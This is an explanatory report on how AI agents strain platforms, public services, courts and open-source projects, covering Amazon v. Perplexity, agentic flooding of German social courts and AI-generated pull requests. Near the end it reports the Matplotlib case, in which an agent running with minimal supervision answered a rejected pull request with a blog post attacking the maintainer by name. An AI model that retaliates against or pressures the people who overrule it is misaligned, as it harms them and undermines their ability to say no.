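Members of a support group for bereaved parents accept one another as people who have been through the same thing, so their entitlement to take part does not extend to sending software to offer condolences. Pattison and colleagues allow such groups to exclude agents, but only as an exception that needs concrete justification. That seems too demanding, since the purpose of the group is justification enough. Even an agent that only reads could do harm if, like Comet's Assistant, it sent screenshots of other members' messages to a company's servers. Looking up the time of the next meeting is harmless, though, so a group could keep agents out of its conversations but let them read its calendar.

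A platform invites suspicion when it bars outside agents while promoting its own. Amazon has a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. Pattison and colleagues say a company shouldn't block agents to protect its competitive position, even if it describes the reason as security. But unequal treatment doesn't prove that security is a pretext, because Amazon can inspect Rufus, limit what it does and switch it off, and can't do the same with Muse. A fair test would be whether Amazon publishes the standard its own agent must meet and admits any rival that meets it.

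US competition law does little to impose such a test. The Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* that firms generally have no duty to help their competitors, and Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on that case. They see more promise in consumer protection law. If a site claims to offer full access but secretly slows its customers' agents, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat this as deception.

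### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on agents' access began in November 2025, before most people had heard of personal agents, when Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that Comet stored customers' login details only on their devices, and that Amazon cared more about showing them adverts (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

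To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, and its customers' permission made no difference.

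On that view, a user's permission alone would never be enough to authorise an agent. In a paper dated 16 July 2026, before the appeal ruling, Pattison and colleagues saw a standard forming under which an agent would need permission from both the user and the platform.

The injunction had little time to take effect, because two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended it by 17 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it, given that Amazon was relying on a law passed decades before AI agents spread, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

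On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, concluding that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not decide whose permission an agent needs. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law can treat Perplexity as a person because it is a company, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They sent instructions to the user's browser, which communicated with Amazon.

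The judges used this point to distinguish an earlier case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They found the Assistant closer to BrandTotal's browser extension, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Unlike the extension, the Assistant also decided where to click, but neither company's servers had contacted the site directly.

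The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. The claim under California's law failed for much the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

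The ruling fits the comparison between an agent and a browser, but it doesn't establish a right to delegate. Whether the agent runs on the user's laptop or in a data centre makes no difference to the moral argument, because the user has granted the same authority, but it may matter a great deal in law. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. If one of OpenAI's Dots visits a shop from its cloud computer, the shop is dealing with a machine that OpenAI runs, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not apply.

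According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had shown $5,000 of loss. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a site, and whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. Because this was an appeal about a temporary order, they considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far.

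The court's footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users may turn out to matter as much as the main holding. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where this leaves those users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, they may be the ones Amazon can sue. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but it can easily close their accounts without going to court.

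On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court denied Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended heavily on the technical details of how Comet works, so it may not protect Perplexity for long if new evidence changes the court's understanding of them.

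### Blocking without the courts

Amazon can also exclude an agent without an injunction. It asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, Meta's shopping agent. After Meta declined, Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. People using the agent to shop there saw a pop-up that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

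Constantin sets out several reasons Amazon gave, which vary in strength. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it that Muse would visit the store, and that the agent does not identify itself while browsing. The transparency principle supports the second complaint. Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details and that it scrapes account data, which would be concrete risks if true. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment methods kept in secure storage but cannot see them. An independent audit could largely settle that dispute.

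Amazon's remaining complaint is that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products chosen without using their shopping history. This is a weak reason for a ban, because a customer who sends an agent has chosen to give up those pages and may even prefer shopping without them.

Other companies besides Amazon, eBay and Resy exclude agents. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban users who even experimented with OpenClaw-style automated access, according to Pattison and colleagues. WhatsApp has added restrictions to its terms. Threats against accounts work even when detection is poor, because a user could lose years of messages or seller ratings for the sake of a little convenience.

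These bans discourage developers from being open about their agents. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity refused because an agent that does so is easy to block. An agent that hides, though, gives sites a fair reason to distrust it and makes it harder for them to tell a customer's helper from a thief. Developers have little reason to identify their agents until sites promise to admit honest ones, which sites have little reason to do while agents can visit in disguise. Pattison and colleagues' principles therefore have to be adopted together. If agents had to identify themselves but had no right of entry, platforms could block them more accurately.

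### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that would impose both duties. He released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The hope behind it is that independent agents could provide a "counterweight to platform domination", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026).

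The bill would give users the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and manage their account settings on large platforms, on the same terms as the users themselves. The June draft covered social media, e-commerce, personal finance and AI services, and defined a large platform as one with more than 50 million monthly US users, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. This threshold would exclude small bookshops and hobby forums, where the case for compulsory access is weakest, but it would probably also exclude many banks.

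Under the arrangement Davis Wright Tremaine describes, an agent's provider would register with the FTC and certify that it meets a set of duties, which users could not waive. Its agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, protect data and keep auditable records. Providers could not use the data for advertising. In return, a platform would have to offer registered agents an interface "functionally equivalent" to the one users get, without favouring its own agents. It could still impose security conditions and revoke an agent's access where appropriate, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for proving an agent's identity and authority.

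This would largely remove the developers' reason for hiding. A platform could no longer reject an agent that identified itself merely for being an agent, and it would know whom to complain to. But the FTC would have to decide many disputes about whether an interface is equivalent. A platform that wanted to frustrate rivals could build one that works but is slow, or lacks the discounts that people see on the ordinary site.

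The bill also assumes that agents will enter through this separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user, as Comet does. Even if the bill passed, such agents might still be limited to what the terms of service and the courts allow. The bill also does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user, or who pays if an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions.

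The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner or someone else would have to introduce it again.

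## Public services that relied on effort to limit demand

A court or benefits office usually has to deal with whatever a citizen sends, whereas Amazon can turn an agent away and lose at most a sale. Many courts and benefits offices would struggle if everyone who could apply did. They have stayed within their budgets partly because applying is slow and tiresome.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the British consultancy Public Digital, describes in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* how he asked the AI agent OpenClaw whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, a local property tax. The agent found that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. Loosemore stopped it there, but he thinks it would have compared floor areas and past sale prices, written a better appeal than he could, and submitted it. He estimates that this would have taken him one click and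 about 12p.

### Friction as unplanned rationing

Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the friction people face when dealing with government, and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each kind of cost to the agent abilities that could reduce it.

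Before applying for a housing benefit, for instance, a person has to find out that it exists, understand the rules and work out whether they qualify. A language model can explain the rules in plain words and check them against the person's circumstances. An agent that searched regularly could point out a benefit its user had never heard of.

Compliance costs are the practical work of writing letters, filling in forms, finding old payslips and meeting deadlines. Language models write fluent legal prose, and agents can also use websites, attach the payslips and track the deadlines.

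Psychological burdens come from explaining the same misfortune to one official after another, waiting without news and coping with refusals. An agent that remembers the whole case can press the office for an answer and contact its user only when the user has a decision to make.

People tend to ask for more when asking gets easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to a 33 percent rise in reports, long before AI agents were available.

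The effort needed to use public services limits demand for them, though usually nobody has decided that it should. *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, points out that governments design services for an expected level of use, and that not everyone claims what they are entitled to. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some governments tolerate administrative burdens knowing that they reduce claims, or even keep them for that reason.

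Friction is more likely to put off people who are poor or unused to computers, and they often need the money most. Using friction to limit demand might be defensible if the people who gave up on a form were mainly those who did not need the money much.

### A worked example

A simple model treats filing a claim as a bet. A person files when

pB > c,

where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit and c is what filing costs in time, effort and money. Individuals rarely calculate like this, and stigma also keeps people away, but Schmitz and colleagues note that the model often describes whole populations well.

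Suppose an office has refused a €200 payment to each of 100,000 people, each of whom would have a 30 percent chance of winning it on appeal. An appeal is then worth €60 to each of them. The effort of filing, valued in euros, is spread evenly from €0 for a retired lawyer with a free afternoon to €300 for someone with two jobs who struggles with official letters. Only the people for whom it is below €60 appeal, which is a fifth of the total, or 20,000.

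Agents then cut everyone's cost by nine tenths. The highest cost is now €30, less than the €60 an appeal is worth, so all 100,000 people appeal. The office can bring the number of appeals back to its old level by charging a €54 fee. An appeal is then worthwhile only for people whose remaining cost is below €6, which is again a fifth of them.

| | Cost of filing | Fee | Appeals | Successful | Unsuccessful |
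|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | €0–300 | None | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| With agents | €0–30 | None | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| With agents and a fee | €0–30 | €54 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

Without the fee, agents lead 24,000 more people to appeal and win. If the office decides appeals correctly, these people had valid claims that were going unpaid. The office needs another €4.8 million to pay them, and its staff have to read 56,000 more appeals that fail.

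One advantage of limiting demand with a fee rather than effort is that the fee brings in €1.08 million, which could pay for staff, whereas an hour lost to a confusing form benefits nobody. In theory, the fee also selects the same 20,000 people, because those who found filing easiest before still do.

But the arithmetic works only if €54 matters equally to everyone. A claimant with €40 to last until the end of the month can't pay it, however good the appeal, and a wealthier neighbour will hardly notice it. In practice the office would select people by their ability to pay instead of by their time and skill.

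### Evidence that agentic flooding is happening

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents substantially strain a government service by causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to it. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

The search for examples began with a language model, which used web search to list services that might be affected in 12 countries, covering the same 13 areas of government in each. This produced 2,288 candidates. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of them and criticised the results, and Schmitz reviewed every recommendation to accept or reject a case. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI.

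The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87 percent of cases, the main cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text from a language model. Most people still submitted that text by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. What they call agentic flooding has therefore come mainly from chatbots so far.

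The design cannot show that AI caused any of these surges. It also cannot show how common flooding is, because the search kept only positive cases. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures, and some of those were rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Loosemore, who draws on Schmitz's data, says that UK benefit appeals have risen by over 60 percent since the first AI tools for benefits appeared that year, but the timing alone doesn't show that the tools caused the rise.

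Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would mean that many different bodies had made mistakes independently. But those mistakes might not be independent, because officials read the same news and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The search may also have missed many cases, because a form filled in by an agent looks the same as one filled in by a person, whereas a strange letter full of invented case law is easy to spot.

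Researchers can check court documents more directly, because they can examine the text itself. The Decoder reports on a test in which researchers ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints from US federal courts through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged only one of 800 documents from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. It flagged 1 percent of complaints from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. This is good evidence that people are using AI to write complaints, but it doesn't show how many of them would have sued without it.

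### Germany's social courts

Some of the most detailed figures come from Germany's social courts, which review decisions about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants need no lawyer and rarely pay costs, so they can easily challenge a decision about a wheelchair or parental allowance, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). The newspaper cites a survey by a judges' journal, which found that ordinary suits rose by 10 percent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 percent. Urgent applicants seek a provisional ruling, usually within weeks, and must show that their claim is probably valid and can't wait.

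At the social court in Duisburg, urgent applications rose from 705 to 1,080, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The court thinks applicants' use of AI was largely responsible, especially in the second half of the year. Many applicants had no lawyer and used free AI tools because of a language barrier or a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a paper published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

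*Justiz im Wandel* (2026), a magazine of the judges' association in the state of Hesse (Richterbund Hessen), reports that AI-written filings often lack a clear focus and contain contradictory requests and invented case law. This creates extra work for judges, who can't dismiss the filings for these flaws because they have to work out what the claimant wants. Nearly all of these filings include an urgent application, so courts handle them before ordinary suits that have been waiting longer, some of which concern people's livelihoods.

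Waiting times in Hesse's social courts fit this description. In 2025, urgent cases took an average of 1.2 months, down from 1.5, while ordinary suits took 20.7 months, up from 20, according to the Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). In Duisburg, however, ordinary suits also got faster.

Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI, since the courts do not count AI-written filings. The social court in Gelsenkirchen says in its *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) that it bases its estimates on judges' experience, because people rarely label AI-written text. The federal government told parliament that it had no concrete findings of a current rise in AI-written filings.

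The rise in social court cases has other possible explanations. Wilhelm Wolf, president of Hesse's higher social court, points to a weak economy and rising living costs, and expects welfare reforms to bring more cases. The courts had also been unusually quiet before the rise. New cases across Germany fell by a total of about 182,000 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026). Hesse's seven social courts received 20,330 new cases in 2025, almost 20 percent more than in 2024 but fewer than in 2020. In the first quarter of 2026, they received 46 percent more cases than a year earlier.

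In Duisburg, urgent applications in disputes over basic income support rose by 45 percent in 2025, while ordinary suits rose by only 1 percent. Hardship alone would probably have increased both, so the difference suggests that AI contributed.

### Whether a surge is harmful

Loosemore expects much of the new demand to be entirely legitimate, and German figures offer some support for this. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports that people lodged about half a million objections to job centres' decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of the objections resolved that year led to at least a partial correction. In about half of those cases, the reason was an official's error or omission.

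If AI leads people to challenge wrong decisions they would otherwise have accepted, their objections reveal money that the state already owed. The figures on corrected decisions come from a report that claimants' groups published to argue for better legal advice. But these groups don't decide objections, so their sympathies can't have caused the corrections.

The new claims may still be weaker than the old ones. Richterbund Hessen considers most AI-driven cases currently unfounded. But most cases failed anyway. In 2025, claimants won at least partly in only 16 percent of the Hesse social courts' rulings on urgent applications.

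As filings rose nationally, the share of urgent rulings in Saxony that claimants won at least partly fell from 26.1 percent in 2024 to 24.4 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. Assuming Saxony's urgent rulings grew by 47 percent, as applications did nationally, the success rate would have dropped to about 18 percent if every extra application had been worthless.

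This suggests that many of the extra applicants in 2025 had cases about as strong as everyone else's. The calculation leaves out cases that ended without a ruling, and Saxony's growth may have differed from the national figure. It also excludes 2026, when the rise was sharper. According to Sell, urgent cases against job centres from January to July were up 125 percent on the year before.

Delays in one office can also cause a surge of filings in another. The Decoder reports that people without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year in the federal court district of Vermont, but filed over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide on their long-delayed green card or citizenship applications. Online guides recommended using Microsoft Copilot to draft the complaint, but the agency's delays were the main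 reason the judges had much more to read.

Legitimate claims can still hurt other claimants. In the worked example, if the office can read only 20,000 appeals a year, it will need five years to read all 100,000. Some of the 30,000 people with good claims will then wait longer than before, and a few may give up or die before the office reaches them. Effort no longer keeps the number of applications down, so how many people get an answer in time depends on the queue. Someone with a good claim can also weaken it by burying it in 300 pages, a length some filings in Saxony have reached.

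Some surges in demand are harmful whatever condition the service is in. Schmitz and colleagues' cases include people in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits, and organised campaigns in the United States to challenge other people's voter registrations. Even a few such campaigns can take up time that officials should spend on everyone else. But most of the 84 cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

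So far the damage has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for larger budgets, but less strain than some earlier mass-comment campaigns caused. They expect the greatest risk where successful claims pay well and people have held back mainly because filing is difficult, as with tax returns and civil claims.

### What governments do about it

Governments have explicitly responded to flooding in 56 percent of the 84 cases, usually with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. The table compares four stronger responses. Schmitz and colleagues count fees and limits together as friction.

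| Response | Who is most likely to lose | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | People short of money | 14, including limits |
| Limits on access or volume | People with several genuine claims, or a lot to explain | 14, including fees |
| AI in processing | People whose cases are unusual | 21 |
| Redesign of the service | People whose circumstances don't fit the new form | 13 |

Fees are attractive because any office that can take payments can introduce them quickly. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. In Germany, Wolf wants to reconsider whether the social courts should stay free of charge, and Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for suits, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). On 20 November 2026 the newspaper taz reported that Germany's state justice ministers had called for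 measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Their resolutions are not binding, but the federal justice ministry often follows them, according to Schebitz's *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (2026).

A fee that applied only to AI-written applications would be hard to administer. People seldom label such text now, and a fee would give them a reason to hide their use of AI. A court that relied on a detector would sometimes charge people who had not used AI. Even when the detector was right, the court might be charging someone who had used AI only to write in correct German.

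If the court charged everyone a fee, people who say they can't afford to wait for their money would have to pay it. The court could exempt poor claimants, but in disputes over basic income support that would exempt nearly everyone. Many countries also prohibit fees for welfare applications.

Refunding the fee to people who win would be fairer. In the worked example, a refundable fee would need to be about €77 to hold appeals at 20,000, because claimants would expect to lose it only 70 percent of the time. Someone with a 90 percent chance of success would lose less than €8 on average. This would favour strong claims over weak ones, which effort did not reliably do, but claimants would still need €77 up front to appeal.

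Limits work well against a few people who send a great deal. Beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that an administrative court in Berlin barred one man from using the justice system's online mailbox after he sent more than 180,000 pages, about 800 a day. A page limit would have stopped him much sooner, whether or not he used AI, but it would do nothing about 100,000 people who each send one appeal. A cap on appeals per person also requires identity checks, and it could shut out a disabled person who has separate disputes with a health insurer, a pension fund and a job centre.

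A limit on length might do less harm than a fee. An agent can easily shorten a letter, so people who use AI would lose little. The limit would be harder on someone who writes without AI and has a complicated story, so courts would need to allow exceptions. Japanese authorities used a cruder limit when they blocked some internet addresses from sending comments to a public consultation.

Governments can also reduce what claimants stand to gain, by cutting payments, narrowing eligibility or fining people whose claims fail. This works however capable agents become, because it changes B in the model rather than c. But it leaves everyone entitled to the old amount worse off, including people who never used AI. Governments may do it anyway where a budget assumed that many people would never claim. In most countries legislators would have to approve the change, so at least someone would have to defend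 it in public.

Using AI in processing is the most common of the four responses, though in nearly all of the 21 cases the tool handles only one step. British planners use AI to analyse the sentiment of public comments, and Brazil uses it to detect forged medical certificates. A program that found the actual request in a 300-page filing would save judges a lot of reading, but it might miss the one unusual fact that would decide the case, and a claimant without a lawyer would find it hard to notice the omission. Agents could do more than read, but many laws restrict automated decisions, and deciding cases involves more than processing them.

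Using AI to process submissions would not fix every procedure. The British civic technology charity mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* distinguishes requests that benefit only the person making them, requests whose answers also benefit others, and contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Planning disputes are contests, and officials may take the number of objections as a sign of how strongly people feel. Once anyone can generate objections with AI, officials can learn very little from the number, even if software counts and summarises them perfectly. mySociety would prefer a process in which neighbours and builders work out what they can both accept.

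mySociety recommends publishing answers that are useful to people other than the requester. Its website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom-of-information requests and the replies, so someone with the same question can read the existing answer. Publishing answers would suit Australia better than a fee, which discourages new requests as much as repeated ones. Similarly, if hundreds of objections show that job centres have misread the same rule, correcting the mistake for everyone would prevent later objections, whereas a fee would leave it in place.

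Redesign can also make filing easier without encouraging 300-page letters. A German judges' group, NRV (2026), proposes a simple digital route into the social courts that would help people as they file. A form could ask which decision the claimant disputes, why they think it is wrong and what will happen if the court doesn't act soon. Someone whose problem doesn't fit the form would need to talk to a person.

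For some benefits, TNO suggests paying eligible people automatically, without applications. In the worked example, an office that already held the right records could identify and pay the 30,000 people with good claims, and the other 70,000 would have little reason to appeal. The €4.8 million would still have to be funded, but staff would have far less to read.

All 13 redesigns that Schmitz and colleagues found were small changes that fell far short of that, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real. Larger changes require several agencies to cooperate, often need new laws, and can take years or even decades. Schmitz and colleagues think governments may well fall back on fees and other friction when a surge arrives, because nothing else will be ready in time.

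## Volunteer projects and journals that rely on reciprocity

Many open-source software projects and scientific journals depend on volunteers to review submissions, and those volunteers can stop whenever they like. These projects and journals have kept going partly because of reciprocity, the expectation that people who take up reviewers' time will give some back. A programmer whose first change took a stranger an evening to check might later check other people's changes, and a scientist who publishes papers is supposed to review some too.

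An open-source project lets anyone use and change its code. An outsider who wants to improve the shared version sends a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, describes the old bargain in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). He felt that maintainers owed a review to anyone who had gone to the trouble of learning DataFusion, its programming language and its procedures. He used to put newcomers first because he saw teaching them as an investment in the community (*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb, 2026).

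A coding agent can now produce a pull request from a one-sentence instruction, so a pull request is no longer evidence that its sender cares about the project. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

### Why good contributions still form a queue

A review queue can form even if every contribution is good, though bad code makes it worse. Suppose a project's volunteers spend 20 hours a week on reviews and each pull request takes two hours, so they can review ten a week. While people write code by hand, nine arrive each week and the volunteers keep up. Agents then raise the number to 15. All 15 are worth merging, but the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year. Anyone who sends a useful fix then will wait six months for an answer.

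Reciprocity changes the arithmetic. Let a be the number of pull requests a week, h the hours of review each one needs, r the hours of reviewing that senders give back for each request, and H the hours that the regular volunteers supply. The queue grows when

a(h − r) > H.

If senders give nothing back, the 15 requests take 30 hours of volunteer time, at two hours each, and the volunteers have only 20. If senders give back one hour per request, the volunteers need to find only 15 hours. If senders give back the full two hours, the project can handle any number of requests. Few contributors ever gave back as much time as their reviewers had spent on them. Most of the time given back came years later from the small number who stayed, which was enough while there were few requests. Agents increase the number of requests, and they may also reduce the time given back per request, because someone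 who doesn't use the software has little reason to stay.

*Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes one such person, a job-seeker. Recruiters look at candidates' contributions on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. A candidate can ask an AI model to list some interesting projects, find faults in them and submit fixes, without having used any of the projects. Lamb thinks most people who send him AI-generated code mean well, but their submissions still add to the queue.

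In 2019 curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions, began paying people who reported security vulnerabilities. This bug bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. For years more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5 percent, largely because of AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

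By April the junk reports had stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities as 15 to 16 percent again, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better AI tools probably contributed more to this change than the end of the bounty, because people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

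The improvement made Stenberg's job harder, because a maintainer can often dismiss a bad report in minutes, but when a vulnerability is real, someone has to confirm it, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and warn users. In *ignore the slop*, he calls high volume combined with high quality a much harder challenge than the earlier junk reports. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week, was working longer than he ever had, and his wife was worried about him.

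In June, Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list because security reports had kept him from reviewing other contributors' pull requests. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and its maintainers spent some of the month on the neglected requests. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from it.

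### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to submit a pull request intended to make the library slightly faster (Willison, 2026). The agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue", which Matplotlib uses for tasks suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request.

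The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of gatekeeping. The agent insisted that the code was fine and that he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

Matplotlib already required a human in the loop for new code, to ease the load on its volunteers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the possible speed improvement himself. He spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from a useful, low-risk task. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged anyone's version. A human beginner would also have been disappointed, but would have learned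 something from the review.

It was unclear at first whether a person had told the agent to write the post or the agent had acted alone. Shambaugh thought both were possible. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a set-up with minimal supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen online by then took the agent's side. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the affair in an article containing quotes from him that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

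### Review time and beginner tasks

Agents that take on a project's beginner tasks use up reviewers' time and remove a way of training people. Most complaints are about review time. Matplotlib's Tim Hoffmann, quoted in Fuqua's *agentic smack down*, wrote that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". The review problem would largely disappear if AI tools became good enough to do the reviewing.

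Agents would still get in the way of training beginners even if reviewing their code took no effort. Shambaugh could have written the faster code himself in less time than he spent preparing the task, but he wanted a beginner to write it. Fuqua compares an agent that takes such a task to a robot that eats all the sandwiches at a volunteer orientation. Even if the agent does the task perfectly, Matplotlib gets a small improvement and no beginner learns from the work.

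Suppose 50 beginners a year complete a first task at a project, five of them become regular contributors, and one of those five eventually becomes a maintainer. If agents take four fifths of these first tasks, the project will gain a new maintainer only once every five years. As older maintainers leave, H in the formula falls and the queue lengthens. The remaining maintainers might not notice the shortfall for years, because beginners take that long to become maintainers.

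Lamb is less attached to the training role. He thinks open source has become a much less valuable way to learn programming, because AI tools explain things faster than overworked maintainers can. He is probably right about programming, but maintainers also need to know the reasons for a project's earlier choices and how to turn down a colleague's favourite idea, which people learn mostly by taking part. Lamb plans to focus mostly on helping DataFusion's users understand and improve it.

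Employers may be making a similar mistake. Borri and colleagues found that firms more exposed to agents cut back on junior job postings but not senior ones, and those firms will eventually need new senior staff. Shambaugh and Lamb describe what they have seen in their own projects, so their accounts can't show whether fewer beginners are becoming maintainers overall.

### Bans, disclosure and limits

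Open-source projects are more accepting of AI than these stories might suggest. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular GitHub projects, and found that 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 14.9 percent forbid it. Two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code. However, Hora and colleagues found policies at only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects.

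Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* is stricter than most. Contributors may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved without it. Agents may not open pull requests or post comments on their own. Matplotlib also closes AI-generated pull requests on "good first issues".

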